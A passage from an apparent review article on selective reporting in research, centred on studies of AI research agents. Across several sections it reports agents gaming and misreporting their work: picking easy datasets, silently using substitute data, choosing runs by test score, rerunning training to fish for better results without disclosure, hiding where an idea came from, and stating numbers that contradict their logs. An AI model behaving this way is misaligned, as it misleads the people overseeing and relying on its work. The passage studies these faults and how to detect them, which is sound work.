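A team can also write its list of specifications while blind to the results. Someone outside the team shuffles the bedtimes among the pupils and gives the team the shuffled file. The team can check it for missing answers, extreme values and models that fail to run, but any link in it between bedtime and absence is due to chance. The team finalizes the list and then receives the real data.

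Blinding still allows sensible decisions that depend on the data. In the arm-circumference study, the researchers could have worked with shuffled arm measurements and still seen that two questions fitted poorly with the rest. They would then have decided whether to remove those questions without knowing how removal affected the result. But shuffling can't prove that nobody on the team had seen the original file, and it doesn't erase what a language model learned in training.

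Splitting the sample lets researchers explore one part of the data freely and test their choice on the other. If a planned test would detect an effect 79% of the time in the full sample, it would detect the same effect about 50% of the time in half of it. The replay test has similar power, although a researcher who splits the data can also pick the wrong outcome in the first half.

The second half is a fair test only if nobody has used it. Suppose there is no real link, but the sleep team knows that its favoured specification has a z-score of 2.0 in the full data. The team then splits the pupils at random and presents the second half as untouched. An untouched half would give a significant result in the predicted direction 2.5% of the time, but this one will do so about 22% of the time, because its pupils contributed to the result the team already knew. If the team tries five random splits,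 at least one will appear to confirm the link about 71% of the time.

An agent that remembers a published result creates the same problem. The original researchers used all the rows to get that result, so neither half of the data is new evidence about a choice based on it.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Some studies use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to judge from food diaries whether people ate less. The researcher can reword the prompt until the model gives the desired answer. An ordinary preregistration does little to prevent this, because anyone can try prompts on an existing model before choosing which one to register.

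Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register the whole procedure and the rules for which future models are eligible, then run the study on the first eligible model released after registration. Nobody outside the developer could have tuned a prompt to that model before the researchers registered their plan. In the period Thomas and colleagues studied, the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

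Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, and the second day should have been lower in calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a "hack" when a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of pairs.

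In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks that could be checked on a later model (73.9%) failed to carry over, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary task. In a preregistered test of the study's own protocol, six of seven hacks failed on the first eligible model released after the preregistration.

In the diary task, 53 out of 100 is well within chance. By the paper's calculation, a conventional test would require 59, and only two of the 184 usable diary results reached that level. About 24% of the results counted as hacks, and 27% of hacks recurred on the next model. A prompt that had "worked" on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work on the next. This supports treating the next model as a nearly fresh test, but most of the hacks that didn't recur may have been noise. In the review task, 26% of hacks recurred, compared with an overall hack rate of 12%, so some prompts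 did have a lasting influence.

An analyst who waited for a newer model without committing to a procedure could still report a false effect. Four of the six models released after the preregistration gave one under at least one of the 11 combinations.

The protocol protects only the evidence that the new model produces. The food diaries already exist, so a researcher could have read them, or tried other questions on them, before registering this one. A researcher could also register many procedures privately and publish only one that succeeds. If each had an independent 27% chance of carrying over, ten private registrations would give a 96% chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point to existing safeguards. The registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo.

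## What have AI research agents and their operators left out?

An AI research agent can choose among datasets, metrics and runs before it writes its paper, and its operator can then choose among the finished papers. Researchers can catch either kind of selection only by controlling what the agent sees or by reading the full log of its work.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports controlled tests of two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both can turn a task description into a finished paper without human help.

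Luo and colleagues invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might accept only strings with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The systems had to build a model that predicts whether the rule accepts a string. Because the task was artificial, Luo and colleagues could set the difficulty and error rate of every dataset.

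### Which datasets did the systems choose?

To test whether the systems choose favourable benchmarks, Luo and colleagues asked each one to pick four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. They gave the datasets random five-letter names to hide their difficulty and shuffled the list for every run. They ran each system 1,000 times with the best score achieved so far shown beside each name, and 1,000 times without these scores. The scores were higher for easier datasets.

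With the scores, The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its datasets from the easiest of five levels, up from 18% without them, and 25% from the two hardest, down from 42%. The scores were the only difference between the two conditions, so they caused the shift. These figures cover only the roughly one-third of its plans that named any datasets.

Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. A system choosing at random would do that about once in 4,845 runs. Removing the scores barely changed the rate. Luo and colleagues had shuffled the list, so choosing the first four favoured neither easy nor hard datasets. Real operators seldom shuffle their lists, and if one put the favourable datasets first, the agent would nearly always choose them.

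Luo and colleagues stopped the runs before the experiments began, so neither system had any results of its own when it chose datasets. The test therefore shows that The AI Scientist v2 preferred datasets on which earlier methods had scored well, but not whether either system would drop a dataset after its own method failed on it.

### Swapped data and arbitrary metrics

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems peeked at the test data, the examples set aside for the final measurement. They reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, so a higher score would be a warning sign.

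Tests of The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory found no peeking in 20 runs of each system, but some runs had not used the supplied data properly. The AI Scientist v2 worked on a subset or made up its own examples in five runs, and Agent Laboratory did so in two. Four of those five AI Scientist runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, far above what the supplied data allowed. Agent Laboratory mentioned neither substitution in its papers, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left out its own too.

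The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs for using substitute data was faster training or prototyping. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours shortcuts that score well, but they did not test this separately. A multiverse analysis of one of these runs could vary every model and setting and still find near-perfect accuracy throughout, because every specification would use the easy substitute data.

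For the test of metrics, Luo and colleagues devised two measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to strings with many different shapes, and the other to strings with many colours. Neither is better for the task. They planted errors in the test data that lowered one measure more than the other, by three to five percentage points for a simple model. A system that chose by results would report only the higher measure. They also varied which measure came first in the instructions.

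When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether it was the higher or the lower of the two. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. Its logs show that it chose which measures to report while planning, before it had any results. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs. In another 16, it reported neither and used other measures, some of which it had invented.

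Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. But ten runs per condition could easily miss a modest tendency toward it, and the systems had only a few points to gain. This comparison would also not detect a substitute metric that was more flattering than both of the originals.

### Picking the run with the best test score

The clearest evidence of selection is how both systems choose among their own attempts. Each attempt has its own plan, code and results. Within each system, a language model scores the attempts and picks the most promising one to develop or report. Sound practice is to make this choice with validation data, a separate set of examples for comparing versions, and to use the test data only once, at the end.

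Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects from each system and took five attempts from each project, choosing attempts that the training, validation and test scores all ranked in the same order. They then made an altered version in which they reversed only the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A scoring step that ignored the test data would choose the same attempts from the original and altered versions.

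| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

*Share of 200 choices in each condition.*

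The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst attempt from the original records, but it chose that attempt about half the time once the attempt had the best test score. Agent Laboratory also chose that attempt more often in this case, but it still chose the one with the best validation score most often.

This is upstream selection, because the systems choose among whole runs by their results. The experiment measures how strongly they prefer high test scores, not how much they exaggerate the results in their papers. Test and validation scores usually agree, so choosing by either one usually picks the same attempt. If five attempts all have a true accuracy of 80%, the best score on 10,000 test examples will be too high by at most about half a percentage point on average. With 100 attempts and 1,000 test examples, the average excess could reach about three points.

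### Could an auditor tell from the paper?

Luo and colleagues then asked how much an auditor could find without seeing the logs and code behind a paper. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. An AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
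|---|---|---|
| Favourable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Use of test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection among finished attempts | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

A coin toss would be right half the time, so the auditor learned almost nothing from the papers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* that a 2026 version of the study found a larger improvement, from 53.7% to 81.5%.

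Even with the logs, the auditor missed a third of the projects that had selected among finished attempts, and it wrongly flagged 27% of those that had not. Half the projects in the experiment were faulty. If only one project in ten had selected its results this way, about four out of five flags would be wrong. Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match, because the systems seldom or never produced those faults unprompted. Planted faults may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

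### Near-identical runs in newer agents

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 date from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. The evidence on newer agents comes mainly from long projects after which researchers read the agents' records.

One such project is InnovationEval, by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave two agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors (GPUs) to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI measured their work against a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

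Both agents struggled to make progress and began rerunning almost the same training process, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond fabrication* that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset.

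Choosing the best model separately for each dataset exaggerates performance more than choosing one model for all of them. Suppose an agent trains ten equally good models and scores them on four datasets, and each score varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If the agent reports the model with the best average, that average will be about 0.8 points too high. If it reports the best score on each dataset, the average will be about 1.5 points too high, and probably no single model achieved it.

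Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's technique gave no improvement once they discounted the reruns. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method also slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye adjusted for training time and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task. The drop therefore does not measure the effect of selection alone.

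They leave open whether the agents meant to cheat, were confused or behaved incoherently. Regardless, knowing that reruns inflate a score and not reporting those reruns fits the definition of gaming used earlier for human researchers.

A multiverse analysis of the submitted models would probably miss this. If a team scored Fable 5's chosen models with many prompts and several evaluation programs, much of the models' lead might remain, because a lucky training run can produce a model that really is slightly better. But the agent's claim was about the training technique. To test that claim, somebody would have to train new models with and without the technique and report every run.

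Agents can also leave out where an idea came from. When Epoch AI tried newer models whose training data probably included the human paper, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique. It searched the code for the technique's name but never mentioned it in the write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried the technique, gave up after several failed experiments, and then presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty.

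### Agents that gave up their best claims

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found much more scrupulous behaviour. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. It could search the web, but the answer wasn't online yet. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

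Kirgis and colleagues surveyed the project's collaborators before sharing any results. Seven of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agent to cherry-pick its results or search for significant ones, and four expected it to misreport or lie about an experiment's success.

Kirgis and colleagues read the raw exchanges with the model and all the code the agents had saved, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. One agent, which was studying the personas that language models adopt, planned to report that trained traits carry over to new behaviour. It dropped that claim after an early test found no such effect, and later ran a comparison with a rival method that overturned its replacement claim too.

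The other agent was looking for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. None of its ideas worked, so it wrote a paper reporting a negative result. At one point, repeating the work on a second model seemed to reverse that result, which would have made a more interesting paper. The agent checked the statistics and found an error. Assistant agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every instance before the final draft.

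Two clean projects are weak evidence about agents in general. Even if agents concealed something in half of all such projects, two would both be clean a quarter of the time. Kirgis and colleagues also define the misconduct narrowly, as winning a high score for an attractive but unsupported claim. Some of their collaborators thought settling too early on a negative result was a similar fault.

The reviews also raise doubts about the choice of test cases, which an agent can skew towards favourable results even if it keeps every experiment on record. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices" and noted that the traits appeared to be hand-picked. In its final self-review, the agent made much the same point about the traits. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several AI reviewing tools and cited its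 favourable verdict in their final reports, although stricter reviewers kept rejecting the drafts.

Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In InnovationEval, it reran near-identical training without disclosing it. When Kirgis and colleagues gave it the question about changed data, it preregistered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. InnovationEval asked for a score above a strong baseline, whereas an agent writing a paper could report that nothing had worked. This may explain why Sol behaved differently, but the studies also differed in software, budget and subject, and the second included only one run of Sol.

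The objective also matters in the other tests. When an internal step in The AI Scientist v2 picked the most promising attempt, it chose by test score, and the agents that Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding usually led with one. An operator who wants less selective reporting could start by treating an honest null result as an acceptable outcome.

### What an honest agent does not know

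An agent can report everything it did and still be one of 40 that its operator started. Unless the operator gives it access to the other 39 runs, its paper cannot mention them.

Operators who test their systems through peer review can easily report results selectively. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many of them and announce only the acceptances. Acceptance also depends a good deal on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, an operator who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

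According to Kirgis and colleagues, three manuscripts by the AI Scientist v2 entered blind review at a 2025 ICLR conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's operators withdrew it by prior agreement. Disclosing all three submissions is better than announcing only the success. But one in three is the success rate of the submitted manuscripts, and the system's own rate depends on how many it wrote and how people chose among them. If an operator picked the best three of 30, the same result could mean the system produces an acceptable paper once in 30 attempts.

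Liu and colleagues cite an independent 2025 evaluation of the original AI Scientist by Joeran Beel and others. The system proposed 12 experiments. Five failed because of coding errors, and the other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. An operator who released only the remaining three manuscripts would give the impression that the system always reports its numbers correctly.

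Operators also influence results while an agent is still working. Kirgis and colleagues quote a public note on the GPT-5.5 results from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents improve small language models. According to the note, someone prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped early. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do if the operator does it in every run, but if the operator extends only the runs that are going well, the final results will be a poor guide to a typical run. An agent that succeeds in 20% of runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs, and a report of only a successful run would look the same as a report from an agent that always succeeds.

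Selection by operators does less harm when they disclose it and it works against their conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues tried several models and chose Opus 4.8 because it performed best. They also made two pilot runs with less reasoning but did not send the resulting papers to outside reviewers because they thought the quality was too low. In the main experiment, they gave both agents an extra day. All of these choices favoured the agents, yet the reviewers rejected both agents' papers. A reader can therefore trust this negative conclusion more than a positive one reached in the same way.

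### Why a proof survives a thousand failures

Unreported failures weaken some kinds of claims, but not machine-checked proofs. Such a proof is written in a formal language, and a small program verifies each step. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement is true no matter how many attempts the agent made.

If a proof checker wrongly accepted one false proof in a billion, checking a million false proofs would carry only a 0.1% chance of a false pass. In the earlier model, trying 50 closely related specifications raised that chance to 62%.

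| Claim | Do unreported failures weaken it? | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | No | Run the proof checker and read the formal statement |
| A recipe trains a model faster | Somewhat, if the measurements are noisy | Train several models with it |
| Late bedtimes go with absence from school | Yes, particularly failed tests of the same claim | Test it on new data |
| A system solves half the problems it attempts | Yes, because the failures are part of the claim | Count every attempt |

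Searching widely creates one risk for proofs. The checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and whoever translated the problem into formal language may have made a mistake that leaves it much easier than the original. An agent that attempts many problems will tend to solve these easier versions. Suppose it attempts 500 formal statements, ten of which contain such a mistake. If it proves those ten and five of the correctly stated problems, two thirds of its proofs will not settle the question people wanted answered. A mathematician can find the mistakes by reading the 15 proved statements, without knowing about the 485 failures.

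A faster training recipe is also fairly easy to check. Kirgis and colleagues list a project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents searched for quicker ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. If a winning recipe keeps its lead when other people use it, the discarded recipes do not matter. But training varies from run to run, so the best of several hundred recipes may owe part of its measured lead to luck, and the operator should time it again after choosing it.

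Failed attempts matter when an operator makes a claim about the system instead of its output. If an agent produces correct proofs for ten of 500 open problems, its success rate is 2%. An operator who mentions only 20 of those problems, including all ten successes, can make the rate look like 50%. Every proof is still valid, but a customer who pays for attempts at 100 similar problems should expect about two solutions, not 50. If every attempt costs the same, each solution also costs 25 times as much as the smaller count suggests.

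## How much agent gaming happens before, during and after the analysis?

Selection before the analysis, selection during it and misreporting in the write-up can all distort an agent's project. Counting faults does not show which stage matters most, because a rare fault that reverses a conclusion can matter more than many trivial ones. Counts also overrepresent faults that leave more traces, because researchers find those more often.

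The most controlled evidence concerns the analysis itself, because researchers can give many agents the same question and data and compare the answers.

### One dataset, two opinions

Miao and colleagues gave each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state or whether coffee is good for health. For each question, 20 agents received a short statement of one belief and 20 received a statement of the opposing belief, for 160 runs in all. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not request a particular result.

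Each agent worked for ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. At the end it picked one of its 100 results as its finding.

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results on average. The gap between them grew with each round of searching and widened again when the agents picked their findings. On the immigration question, the final gap was 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Human researchers with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data.

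Part of the gap came from how the agents measured immigration. Analyses based on the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative effects, while those based on the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents with a pro-immigration belief had about twice the odds of using the flow. Agents with opposing beliefs also interpreted similar results differently. For example, when two of them saw almost identical, slightly negative estimates, one recorded them as consistent evidence of harm, while the other attributed them to differences between countries and planned further adjustments.

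Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare support. A gap of 0.8 points still appeared, so the search can produce disagreement from noise alone. A gap also remained when they told every agent in advance which measures of immigration and welfare support to use.

AI reviewers found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and agents on both sides passed at similar rates. Three human experts read each report in a sample of 40, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). These rates somewhat overstate the quality of the agents' own work, because another AI agent had already repaired the faulty statistics it found. The reviewers also judged a summary of each analysis and not the code, so they would have missed a summary that misdescribed the work.

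### Ranking a result among its alternatives

To calculate the m-value described earlier, Miao and colleagues rank a reported result t among other defensible analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share with a result ≥ t).

The pool for the immigration question combined the analyses that agents had tried along the way, including those of 20 agents with no stated belief. After review, 4,392 analyses remained. If 88 of them gave a z-score at least as high as the reported one, the m-value would be 2 × 88/4,392, or 0.04. The set cost about $100 to produce and can be used for any report on the same question and data.

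The middle 95% of these analyses had z-scores from −5.3 to 2.9, so sound methods could support either a strong negative effect or a significant positive one. On the scale of the effect, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents did.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 results that human teams had reported. If the teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of the results would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant results. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried.

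The m-value also depends on who builds the comparison set. Two of the three groups of agents that built this set had a stated belief, which probably widened the range of results and made extreme human reports look less unusual. The method currently holds the question and data fixed, so it measures only selection during the analysis. Miao and colleagues suggest extending it to choices of dataset, benchmark and metric.

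### Does an opinion change the result, or only an instruction?

In other experiments, a stated opinion had much less effect. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four language models, fixing the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate in advance. Some prompts called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and others told the agent to look for support. The strongest prompt openly encouraged the agent to search for a favourable specification.

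The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest prompt than under the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made a modest difference. Miao and colleagues cite a similar result from Samuel Asher and others, who tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in 2026. Explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate their estimates, but a hint about the preferred direction shifted the estimates only slightly.

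These results are easier to reconcile with Miao and colleagues' large gap if agents' opinions affect their results mainly through the search for a model. Their agents also agreed in the first round, and they had to try 100 models before choosing one. An agent that stops after a few analyses has fewer opportunities to let its opinion influence the result.

A second study of the immigration data distinguishes the agents' estimates from their conclusions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on each of three prompts. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in two of 20 runs that immigration reduces support for social policy. A prompt stating an anti-immigration belief changed both agents' methods but left their average estimates almost the same. With that prompt, Claude Code reached the same conclusion in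 only five runs, an increase that could be due to chance.

The third prompt told the agents to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, although the average share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule set in advance for what would count as support, such as at least four of six outcomes being significantly negative, compared with half under the neutral prompt.

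Codex's results changed much less, from three supporting runs to five. The share of its estimates that were significantly positive, and so contradicted the hypothesis, fell from 16% to 5%. A search for support could explain that drop, although 20 runs are too few to distinguish it from chance. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that the instruction did not steer Codex's choice of specifications at all.

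A complete multiverse would have exposed most of Claude Code's verdicts by showing readers that three quarters of the estimates did not support them. It would help less with agents that change the estimates themselves. In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026), 14 models analysed simulated hospital prices before and after a merger. The simulated merger raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and did not change them in the other three, so the true effects were known.

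With neutral wording, the newer models came closest to the truth, but several of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, cut their estimates sharply when the prompt began "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". Allen and Peterson conclude that accuracy and resistance to pressure can conflict. However, they measure resistance by comparing each model only with its own neutral estimate, so a model that is badly wrong under every prompt scores as stable.

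### What went wrong in the write-ups

The largest body of evidence on the write-up stage comes from *Into the Unknown* by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026). They asked ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to 15 of the scientists' own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, giving 135 submissions. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a list of conditions, including that every number in the new paper must be traceable to a log.

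GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times against these conditions. No submission met them all, and 114 failed the check on research integrity.

| Fault | Submissions, out of 135 | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code disagree | 90 | Write-up |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | Write-up |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | Write-up |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | Before or during the analysis |
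| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Write-up |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Write-up |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Write-up |

*One submission can have several faults.*

The average failing submission has two or three kinds of fault, so the counts overlap and cannot be added up or turned into shares of all gaming. Use of held-out (test) data is the only fault in the table that clearly involves selection or peeking.

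The rates also varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. A submission had to pass every condition, but these six still never passed when Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions.

Some of the missing work was clearly accidental. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings each, but its launch script included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a completion check that used the script's list of runs instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent never noticed that four planned experiments were missing.

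Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that agents had accepted weak checks of their own work in 58. In 21, the agents had replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower aim. An easier comparison can make a method look better, as a favourable benchmark can. It counts as upstream selection only if the agent chose it because of the results, but the agent may equally have chosen it to save time.

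### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the evidence could be invented, or it could be a real result attached to the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions by hand and found that 53 lacked support. Of those, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

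One paper reported the result of a single run as an average over three runs. Another reported the accuracy of the standard method as that of its proposed method, which was meant to beat it. A third reported an overhead of 1.57 for a quantum circuit, but the only matching figure recorded was the 1.57 seconds that a step had taken.

The timing error looks like carelessness. Crediting the new method with its rival's score could also be careless, but it helps the paper's argument. Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the errors by where the numbers came from. Also sorting them by whether they strengthened the paper's argument would help to separate gaming from carelessness, since careless errors should weaken an argument about as often as they strengthen it.

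Many of the mismatches between papers and code were small. Typically, a paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Such a paper is inaccurate, but its main conclusion may still be right.

The number of failures also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions again with the same instructions and conditions. It passed 12, including seven that the original judge had failed, and failed one of the six that the original judge had passed. Nobody settled which judge was right in the disputed cases. Even the more lenient judge failed 18 of the 30, so misreporting was common by either standard.

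### Which stages could each study observe?

In the next table, "open" means that agents could make the relevant choices and researchers could see at least some of what they did.

| Study | Before the analysis | During the analysis | In the write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Closed: question and data fixed | Open | Barely examined: reviewers saw summaries |
| Bertran and colleagues | Closed: quantity to estimate also fixed | Open | Screened: an AI auditor flagged invalid runs |
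| Alizadeh and colleagues | Closed: question and data fixed | Open | Open: verdicts compared with estimates |
| Allen and Peterson | Closed: question and data fixed | Open | Not examined |
| Lee and colleagues; Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Mostly closed: scientists set the direction | Open within the task's rules | Open: papers compared with code and logs |
| Gunsilius and colleagues | Partly open: choice of outcome, date and participants | Open | Partly open: researchers checked which corrections the reports disclosed |
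| Luo and colleagues | Open: datasets, metrics and attempts | Open | Open: papers compared with logs |
| Owen and Bye | Open: choice of training runs | Open | Open: papers compared with transcripts |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Partly open: choice of claims and test cases | Open | Open: papers compared with code and model exchanges |

The four studies at the top could not have detected an agent dropping a disappointing question or dataset. Giving every agent the same question was sensible for their purpose, because otherwise nobody could have told whether the analysis or the question made the answers differ.

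Bertran and colleagues' auditor rejected a third of all runs for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. It rejected 57% of runs under the strongest prompt and 23% under the neutral one. The remaining runs show selection during the analysis more clearly, but they cannot show how common misreporting was. Because the rejected runs are excluded, a figure based on the remaining runs has a different denominator from one based on Lee and colleagues' unscreened submissions.

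None of the studies measured how operators choose among finished papers. Lee and colleagues published all 135 submissions, including the failures.

### Does misreporting really dominate?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through the original judge's verdicts on each condition. In the published counts, submissions failed 52% of the conditions on agreement between paper and code and 38% of those on tracing numbers, but only 5% of those on selective reporting. These agents wrote full papers and had many opportunities to leave out unwelcome results.

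Some agents also did not select upstream of the analysis when they could have. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden experiments in either of their two main projects, and Luo and colleagues found that Agent Laboratory chose its metrics before it had any results. Poor record-keeping might be a bigger problem with agents than a tendency to search for flattering results.

But the 5% figure depends on what the judge could find. When a reported number contradicts a log, the judge can compare the two because both are in the folder, but a dropped run may leave no record. If a judge catches nine in ten contradicted numbers and one in ten dropped runs, it will count nine times as many contradicted numbers even when the two faults are equally common.

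This benchmark's instructions required files such as a dated plan, logs for each random seed and a record of attempted work, but 128 of the 135 submissions did not fully meet these requirements. A judge would struggle to recognise selective reporting without knowing what the agent had tried. Submissions failed few of the conditions on selective reporting, and those failures may be the cases in which an agent happened to keep the evidence.

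Agents selected more when they had more to choose from and a reason to select. Gunsilius and colleagues let agents choose among outcomes and asked for a compelling finding. On data with no effect, 54% to 98% of the reports led with a significant result. Both agents in Owen and Bye's study repeated near-identical training runs and disclosed little or nothing about it. Neither study gives a rate for ordinary use, because the first asked for a compelling finding and the second covered only two long projects.

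The evidence supports the claim that misreporting is common among current agents, but not that it is more common than upstream selection. Researchers have checked whole papers for misreporting with access to the files, while most of the large experiments used designs that prevented upstream selection.

Much of the misreporting may also not be gaming. An agent that writes 400 instead of 320 has made a false statement, but not necessarily to strengthen its case. Counting only the errors that favour the paper's claim would lower the write-up total by an unknown amount.

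### Harm and detection

The most frequent fault is not necessarily the most harmful. A misattributed number may change one cell in a table or reverse the paper's main comparison. Selecting among specifications can change the sign of a result, as in the immigration data, but the researcher can only choose from results that defensible analyses of that dataset produce. Upstream selection has no such limit, because a researcher who dislikes every result in one dataset can switch to another.

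The stages also differ in what a reader needs to detect a problem. To find write-up errors, a reader needs the agent's files and a careful way to search them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the files missed 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. They built a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly attributed.

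That program can confirm only about a quarter of the numbers in a paper, and most of the numbers it can't confirm are also correct. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the correct numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Readers who have the files can therefore find many write-up errors, though they still have to do some of the checking by hand.

To detect selection during the analysis, readers need the original data but not the agent's files. They can run other specifications and see where the reported result falls. Selection before the analysis is the hardest to detect, because readers can rarely see it in the published data or, as Luo and colleagues' test of an AI auditor showed, in the finished paper.

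Better tools could therefore skew the published counts further toward write-up errors. If researchers routinely check numbers with programs, they will find more of these errors but record about the same amount of upstream selection. The growing gap would reflect the tools, not a change in how agents behave.

### An experiment that would yield a percentage

To find each stage's share of the harm, researchers would have to give agents freedom at all three stages and then remove it one stage at a time. They could simulate datasets, each with many possible questions, and decide in advance which effects are real. Each project would end in one main claim, which they could mark as true or false.

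The experiment needs three switches:

- **Before the analysis.** The agent either chooses its question and dataset after trying as many as it likes, or receives them at random.
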